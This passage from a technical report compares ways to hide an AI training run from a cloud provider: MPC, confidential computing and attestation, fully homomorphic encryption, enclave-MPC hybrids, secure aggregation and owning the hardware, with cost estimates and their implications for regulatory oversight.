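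2. The parties compare the list with the training data on shares and add up the matches.
3. They send their shares of the total to the regulator, which combines them and learns only the number of matches.

The parties check the same shares that they train on, so the developer can't submit a cleaned-up dataset for inspection. An actively secure protocol would also prevent a provider from falsifying the count. Comparing 15 trillion tokens with 1,000 sequences takes at least 15 quadrillion comparisons, so the parties would probably check a random sample instead, which could miss rare sequences.

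A dishonest developer could evade the check by swapping the letters of the genetic code before sharing the data, so that nothing would match the list but the model could still learn the same patterns. The parties could also test the finished model by running the regulator's secret questions through it on shares and revealing only the score. Both checks require the regulator to know what to ask in advance, but investigators often find the right question only after looking at the evidence.

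Bluemke and colleagues describe a project of this general kind, in which Twitter, Microsoft and three governments planned to let outside researchers audit recommender systems without handing those systems over. Auditing existing systems is a much smaller job than checking a training run.

### Several parties in charge of one model

Bluemke and colleagues also suggest that several parties could govern a model together. Organisations that have pooled their data or computing power might do this to make sure they all share in the profits. A company could also give an outside body a say in how its model is used, to prove that it follows the law. That body would then know when and how the company uses the model.

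MPC could enforce such an agreement if the parties never reconstructed the weights. Each party would keep its shares after training, and the model could run only if enough parties took part. If every party's share were needed, any party could veto a use it objected to, but a party that went bankrupt could also make the model unusable. Shamir shares would avoid this by letting, say, any three of five parties run the model, though three colluding parties could then also reconstruct the weights.

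In an ordinary rented training run, the developer collects the shares at the end, reconstructs the weights from them, and can then use the model without asking the other parties. If the parties kept the weights split instead, they would have to compute every answer under MPC, which would be impractical for a large model with millions of users. They could encrypt the finished weights and split only the key among themselves, but once they had decrypted the weights, whoever ran the model could copy them.

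## Other ways to keep the provider out

A developer may reject MPC because of its overhead, or because it can't find independent companies with enough chips. The alternatives differ in whom the developer must trust and how much they add to the cost of training. The table uses the earlier example of a model with 64 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text.

| Method | Whom the developer has to trust | Cost of training |
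|---|---|---|
| MPC | Two or more companies not to pool their shares | About 600 times the chip time for the example model |
| Confidential computing | The chip makers, and the provider not to tamper with the hardware | 10 to 13% more time on one machine, unmeasured on large clusters |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Nobody else, as far as secrecy is concerned | Tens of thousands of years for the example model |
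| Confidential computing and MPC together | As for MPC, but colluding companies would also have to break the hardware protection | Slightly more than MPC |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Whoever owns the machines that do the training | Little more than plaintext |
| Own hardware | The developer's own staff and suppliers | The price of the chips and the buildings |

### How confidential computing works

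Confidential computing leaves the arithmetic of training unchanged but hides it from the cloud provider. The processor runs the developer's software in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the provider's software can't read. The provider's hypervisor can still start and stop the developer's virtual machine.

The processor encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips beside it, with a key that the hypervisor never gets. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, the hardware also encrypts data travelling between the processor and the graphics chips, and from one graphics chip to another.

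Data in the graphics chip's own memory and cores are an exception and stay readable, according to Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves. The memory sits in the same package as the chip, so a snooper would have to get inside the package to tap it. Because the chip works on readable data, it calculates at almost full speed.

Before sending any secrets, the developer has to know that it is dealing with a genuine enclave and not an imitation. The procedure for checking this is called attestation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes its main elements, which work roughly like this:

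1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip and certifies it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The developer sends a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprint. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old answer.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it wanted to run.
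5. If both are correct, the developer sends the keys that decrypt its data and weights.

If the provider had added a line of code that copies the weights elsewhere, the fingerprint would not match. But the fingerprint won't show changes to anything it doesn't cover. Gloria Z notes that an audit of WhatsApp's enclave system by the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps, including settings that change how the software behaves without changing the fingerprint.

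Confidential computing should protect the developer's code as well as its data, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The provider would then not be able to simply read off the model's architecture, as it can with standard MPC. A provider estimating the size of a training run for a regulator would have to count chip-hours instead, which would work about as well as it does for plaintext training because the overhead is small.

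### The overhead on one machine

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained language models on one machine with eight B200 chips, first with the protection on and then off. They used 16-bit (bf16) and 8-bit (FP8) number formats. One of the models was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

| Model | Seconds per step in plaintext | Seconds per step with protection | Overhead factor |
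|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, bf16 | 13.95 | 15.8 | 1.13 |
| 41 billion weights, FP8 | 14.5 | 18.0 | 1.24 |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 | 2.40 | 1.11 |

They put the overhead of bf16 training at 10 to 13% and attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Matrix multiplication took no longer than usual, and the GPUs did not draw more power. The protection used only 0.7 GB of each GPU's 183 GB of memory.

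The FP8 result is harder to explain. Asad and Grunseid argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so traffic takes up a larger share of it, but in their measurements the FP8 step was slightly longer than the bf16 step even without protection. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between chips by at most 18%, which would make a step 1.22 times as long if it consisted only of large transfers. Small transfers took about four times as long, so they may account for some of the difference. A developer can avoid the issue by using bf16, as Asad and Grunseid recommend.

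Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown. They measured speed and assumed the security. They did not measure how long attestation takes or how fast training runs across several machines.

### From eight chips to ten thousand

Confidential computing can protect eight graphics chips working together. Nertney and Mandakolathur described two ways to do this in August 2025. On the older Hopper chips, traffic between the graphics chips stays unencrypted, while on Blackwell the hardware encrypts it. A user on NVIDIA's forum confirmed having eight-chip B200 systems working after NVIDIA released the necessary driver (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*). Asad and Grunseid's training runs are further evidence that multi-chip protection works. Some writing on AI governance is out of date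 on this point. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cited an earlier paper for the claim that confidential computing on graphics chips does "not yet support multi-GPU workloads".

Ansari's broader point still holds, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, not eight. VentureBeat has reported on encryption across a whole 72-chip rack in NVIDIA's Rubin generation, but a large training run would span hundreds of racks. Phala, another company in this business, got groups of protected B300 chips to work but found that there was still a gap in attesting the network that connects them.

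Traffic between machines is the main bottleneck. Normally, a graphics chip exchanges data directly with the machine's network card. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential computing blocks this direct exchange, so the data must go through the processors on both sides. They measured the encrypted channel between a processor and a graphics chip at about 10 GB per second, and using more processor threads did not make it faster.

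Nobody seems to have published the resulting overhead for a large cluster, but a rough estimate is possible. On 10,000 chips, a training step of the example model takes about 0.7 seconds of computing. If the developer divides each copy of the model among 64 chips, each chip holds a billion weights. After every step, each chip sends about 4 GB so that the copies can average their gradients. This takes 0.08 seconds at 50 GB per second, the network speed assumed earlier for a B200, and 0.4 seconds at 10 GB per second. If none of the sending overlaps with the computing, the lower speed lengthens the step from about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds.

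If the developer divides each copy among only eight chips, each chip must send 32 GB, and the step takes about 3.9 seconds instead of 1.3. The overhead factor would therefore be between 1.4 and 3, not counting other traffic between machines or the 10 to 13% overhead within each machine. That would be expensive, but much less so than MPC, which had an estimated factor of about 200 with three times as many chips.

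A new standard called TDISP could remove most of this overhead by bringing network cards inside the protected area, but Asad and Grunseid write that the hardware and driver support it needs was not yet available for the system they tested.

### Trusting the chip maker

With confidential computing, the developer no longer has to trust the provider's software or administrators, but it must trust the chip makers. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce a valid attestation for any software, without having the chip. A dishonest chip maker, or a government with power over one, could therefore help a provider pass off an ordinary machine as an enclave.

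If all the parties use the same chips, the developer depends on the chip maker under MPC too. An attacker would still have to collect shares from several companies, whereas a forged attestation at a single provider would be enough to make the developer hand over its keys.

The arrangement also works only if the chip maker and the provider are different companies. Google and Amazon rent out AI chips they designed themselves. A developer that trains on those chips would probably have to take the provider's word that it can't read the data.

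Outsiders also find it hard to check whether the chips do what their makers promise. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only one component of NVIDIA's system, a driver module, is open source. The researchers experimented with that module and had to speculate about some parts they could not reach. A later version of the paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

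Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with enclaves, but not a hopeless one. Several projects publish designs for security chips, and some are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. An open design would let outsiders look for mistakes, though they would still have to trust the factory to follow it.

Researchers have also found many flaws in enclaves. Some allow side-channel attacks, in which a snooper infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing or memory-access patterns. NVIDIA's confidential mode switches off the performance counters that could reveal such signs. Gloria Z argues that a long list of flaws does not prove that the approach is broken, because any complex system has bugs. Manufacturers can often fix flaws once they know of them, but a fix that arrives halfway through a training run may be too late for the developer, because a provider that has already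 copied the weights can keep them.

### A curious provider with physical access

A provider can open its own machines, and researchers have repeatedly defeated enclaves by attaching devices to a server's memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) covers one such attack. SecurityWeek reported that an earlier one, TEE.fail, also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics chips, because that attestation relies on the processor's enclave.

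Intel and AMD don't promise to prevent such physical attacks. Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail by repeating that they are out of scope, and AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic" physical attacks in NVIDIA's threat model and exclude "sophisticated" ones, and they say the system should resist devices that listen in on memory. But NVIDIA's system relies on an Intel or AMD processor to protect main memory, so its resistance to such devices there depends on that processor.

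An honest-but-curious provider therefore falls only partly within the manufacturers' threat model.

| What the provider does | Is it still honest but curious? | Do the manufacturers promise protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to read memory with its administrative software | Yes | Yes |
| Records encrypted traffic between the chips | Yes | Yes, on Blackwell |
| Attaches a device to the main memory that only listens | Yes | Not Intel or AMD |
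| Attaches a device that changes or replays data in memory | No, this is active cheating | Not Intel or AMD |
| Opens a graphics chip's package to read its memory | Yes, if the chip still works correctly | Probably not |

The third row matters most. A device that only listens does not change the computation, so a provider that installs one still follows the protocol in the cryptographic sense. Under MPC, the provider would find only its own random-looking shares, whereas a developer using confidential computing relies on the provider not to open the machines.

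That is still much less trust than plaintext training requires. An administrator who logs in remotely should get nothing, and a thief would need access to the building, special equipment and time. Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages normally deter such attacks. They would not deter a provider attacking its own customer, since the provider runs the cameras. The developer could post its own guards or let an independent company seal the machines.

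The developer would also have to know which machines to guard. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research showing that a common way of connecting to enclaves checks the software but not the server's location. An attacker who controls a compromised machine could divert the connection to it without the customer noticing, and the data could end up outside the data centre the developer is guarding.

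### Fully homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers that it can't decrypt. The developer encrypts its data, the provider does the computing, and the developer decrypts the result. The developer needs only one provider, because the data isn't split into shares that could be pooled. The provider can't read the data even if it opens the machine, because the key never leaves the developer.

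A toy version shows how this is possible. The developer picks a secret key, say 1,001. To encrypt the digit 3, it adds a small random multiple of 10 and a large random multiple of the key: 3 + 20 + 57 × 1,001 = 57,080. Encrypting the digit 2 the same way gives 2 + 10 + 34 × 1,001 = 34,046.

The provider multiplies the two encrypted numbers and gets 1,943,345,680. The developer divides this by 1,001 and keeps the remainder. The remainder is 276, and its last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2. Addition works too. The encrypted numbers add up to 91,126, which leaves a remainder of 35, and its last digit is 5, which is 3 + 2.

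The small multiples of 10 are called noise. Without them, every encryption of zero would be a multiple of the key, and anyone with a few of these could find the key as their common factor. But the noise grows with each multiplication. The remainders started at 23 and 12, and their product is 276. If the provider multiplied the result by the encrypted 2 again, the remainder should be 3,312, but a remainder must be smaller than the key, 1,001. The developer would get 309 and read off 9 as the last digit instead of 2.

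Real FHE schemes use far larger numbers and different mathematics, but their noise also grows. Before it gets too large, the machine has to run a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which reduces the noise without decrypting anything. FHE offers only addition and multiplication, so the machine has to approximate functions such as ReLU with formulas made of these two operations.

Huang and colleagues estimate that one graphics chip would take 149 seconds to process a single 128-token text this way with BERT-base, an already trained model with 110 million weights. The same chip would need a few milliseconds in plaintext, so this method is tens of thousands of times slower.

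Memory is the other obstacle, because an encrypted number can be thousands of times larger than the original. The largest layer of BERT-base would need about 112 GB of graphics memory. Huang and colleagues' chip had less than that, so they calculated both figures from smaller layers. Moving data in and out of the processor's memory instead could make the largest multiplication 30 times slower. With BERT-tiny, which has only 4.4 million weights, everything fitted into 18.6 GB and took 4 seconds.

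FHE compared well with MPC only for a single text over a slow long-distance network, where MPC took 243 to 301 seconds including preprocessing because the parties had to wait for each other's messages. But training uses large batches, and in these tests they helped MPC and not FHE, because a single text already filled the memory under FHE. On the fast local network, MPC with binary conversion processed 0.45 texts per second and FHE processed 0.007.

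These tests left the weights unencrypted on the server. This setup works for a customer who wants to hide a question from the model's owner, but it would not help a developer who wants to hide the model. Hiding the weights too would require the server to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which takes more computation.

### Training on encrypted data

Research on training under FHE is at an early stage. In *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (May 2026) proved that a simple training method converges under FHE, meaning that it settles on a good model despite the approximations. They describe this as the first theoretical analysis of whether such training converges.

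Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most recent timings, from November, in *FELID*. They fine-tuned a language model with two layers, compared with 80 in the example model. One training step on 16 texts took 650.6 seconds on an NVIDIA H200 chip. The best earlier method, which they rebuilt on the same hardware, took 5,238 seconds, eight times as long. Bootstrapping still took more than 60% of their system's time.

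They limited the encrypted computation in ways that would not suit a developer. The server can read the model's original weights, and only a small adapter is secret. They also replaced softmax with a function that is easier to calculate under encryption. The average score across three language tasks was 0.746 with encryption, only slightly below the 0.750 for the same method in plaintext.

If each text has 128 tokens, a length Zhang and colleagues use in one of their benchmarks, the system processes about three tokens per second. At that speed, 10,000 chips would take about 15 years to process 15 trillion tokens with a two-layer model. The example model's layers contain more than 4,000 times as many weights. Some of the work grows more slowly than the number of weights, but the example model would still take tens of thousands of years, and the system would not hide the original weights.

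Researchers have designed special chips that could speed up FHE, but Huang and colleagues knew of none on the market. Even with a chip that made FHE a thousand times faster, the example run would take decades.

### Combining enclaves with MPC

A developer could also put each MPC party's share inside an enclave. *SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for training in untrusted clouds. Every machine must pass attestation before storing or processing any shares. To read the weights, a provider would then have to break the enclave on its own machines and also get shares from the other parties, who would have to break theirs.

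SENTRA can also redistribute the shares when machines join or leave, using a technique called proactive secret sharing. In the earlier example, the shares of 42 were 17, 88 and 37 in arithmetic modulo 100. The machines can add 30, 50 and 20 to these shares without changing the total, because 30, 50 and 20 add up to 0 modulo 100. The new shares are 47, 38 and 57, which still add up to 42. Someone who copied the 17 before the change and the 38 and 57 afterwards would get 12 instead. Refreshing the shares would stop a hacker who breaks into one party in January and another in March from combining the stolen shares, provided that the parties refresh everything in between, including their saved checkpoints.

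The enclaves added 8.3% to the running time, and the system recovered from a failed machine in about 8 seconds. Without enclaves, it trained 1.29 times faster than CrypTen, the open-source MPC library. The 8.3% comes on top of the overhead of MPC, so the combination gives the developer a second layer of protection but is still about as slow as MPC alone.

A developer who combined MPC with enclaves but used a single provider would pay for MPC and probably still depend on the enclaves to keep the shares from the provider. All the machines would be in buildings that the provider controls. A provider that knew how to defeat one enclave could probably defeat the others, especially if they ran on the same chips, and then add up the shares.

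Other hybrids, such as Maverick with its trusted chip, use enclaves to save work, but the secrets are then only as safe as the enclave.

### Why secure aggregation solves a different problem

In federated learning, several participants train the same model on their own data. Each sends its changes to the weights, called an update, to a central server (the aggregator), which averages the updates. The training data stay with the participants, but an update can reveal a good deal about the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation prevents the aggregator from reading individual updates.

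Suppose three participants have the updates 5, 8 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The first and second participants agree on 40, the second and third on 25, and the first and third on 70.

| Participant | Update | Random numbers | Sent to the aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | + 40 + 70 | 15 |
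| Second | 8 | − 40 + 25 | 93 |
| Third | 2 | − 25 − 70 | 7 |

The three numbers add up to 115, which wraps to 15, the same as 5 + 8 + 2. The random numbers cancel out, so the aggregator learns the total and nothing else about the updates. This takes little computing, because the participants only add numbers.

But the first participant had to calculate its 5 before hiding it, and to do so its machine needed the current weights and its training data in readable form. This is no problem for hospitals that use their own computers, but when a developer rents the machines, the provider can read everything on them before secure aggregation begins. The method protects only the aggregation step, which needs protection least because it is small enough for the developer to do itself.

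*HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning a shared model, has the same limit despite much stronger encryption. The participants encrypt their contributions under a key they hold jointly, and nobody ever decrypts the finished model. But each participant trains in plaintext on its own machine, because training under encryption would be "impractical at this scale". The large model at the core of the system is public.

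### Owning the hardware

The simplest way to keep a cloud provider from seeing a training run is for the developer to use its own data centre. It can then train in plaintext at full speed and needs no second company. It still has to trust its employees and the chip maker, and to keep hackers out, but it would have to do this anyway because it holds the finished weights in readable form.

A developer could keep the provider out by buying its own chips, but the expense is hard to justify for a single run. A plaintext run of the example model occupies 10,000 chips for about a week, and a developer that rents them pays only for that week. If it bought them, it would have to keep them busy for years to make the purchase worthwhile. It would also need a building, a power supply and staff, which can take longer to arrange than a rental contract.

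For a large training run, however, owning the chips looks cheap compared with MPC. By the earlier estimate, MPC would tie up 30,000 chips in three neighbouring data centres for four years. That is a large part of a chip's useful life, so the providers would have to charge roughly what the chips cost. A developer that could pay this could instead buy 10,000 chips for a third of the money, finish the same run in a week and use the chips for other models afterwards.

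The choice between buying chips and renting them with confidential computing is closer. Renting for a week costs far less than buying, even if confidential computing adds 10 to 13% to the bill or triples it. Buying makes sense for a developer that trains constantly or can't accept the risk of a provider opening the machines.

A developer could also choose an intermediate option, such as putting its own servers in a colocation company's building or using confidential computing on chips it owns. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the technology for clouds and for customers' own premises. On its own premises, a developer would control the doors and cameras, and the technology would protect the weights from the developer's own administrators.

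Owning the hardware removes the provider as a source of information for governments. Ansari points out that providers' billing and usage records do not cover machines that developers run on their own premises. Governments could still estimate the size of such a data centre from its power use, but they would need the developer's own reports or on-site inspectors to learn the details of a training run.
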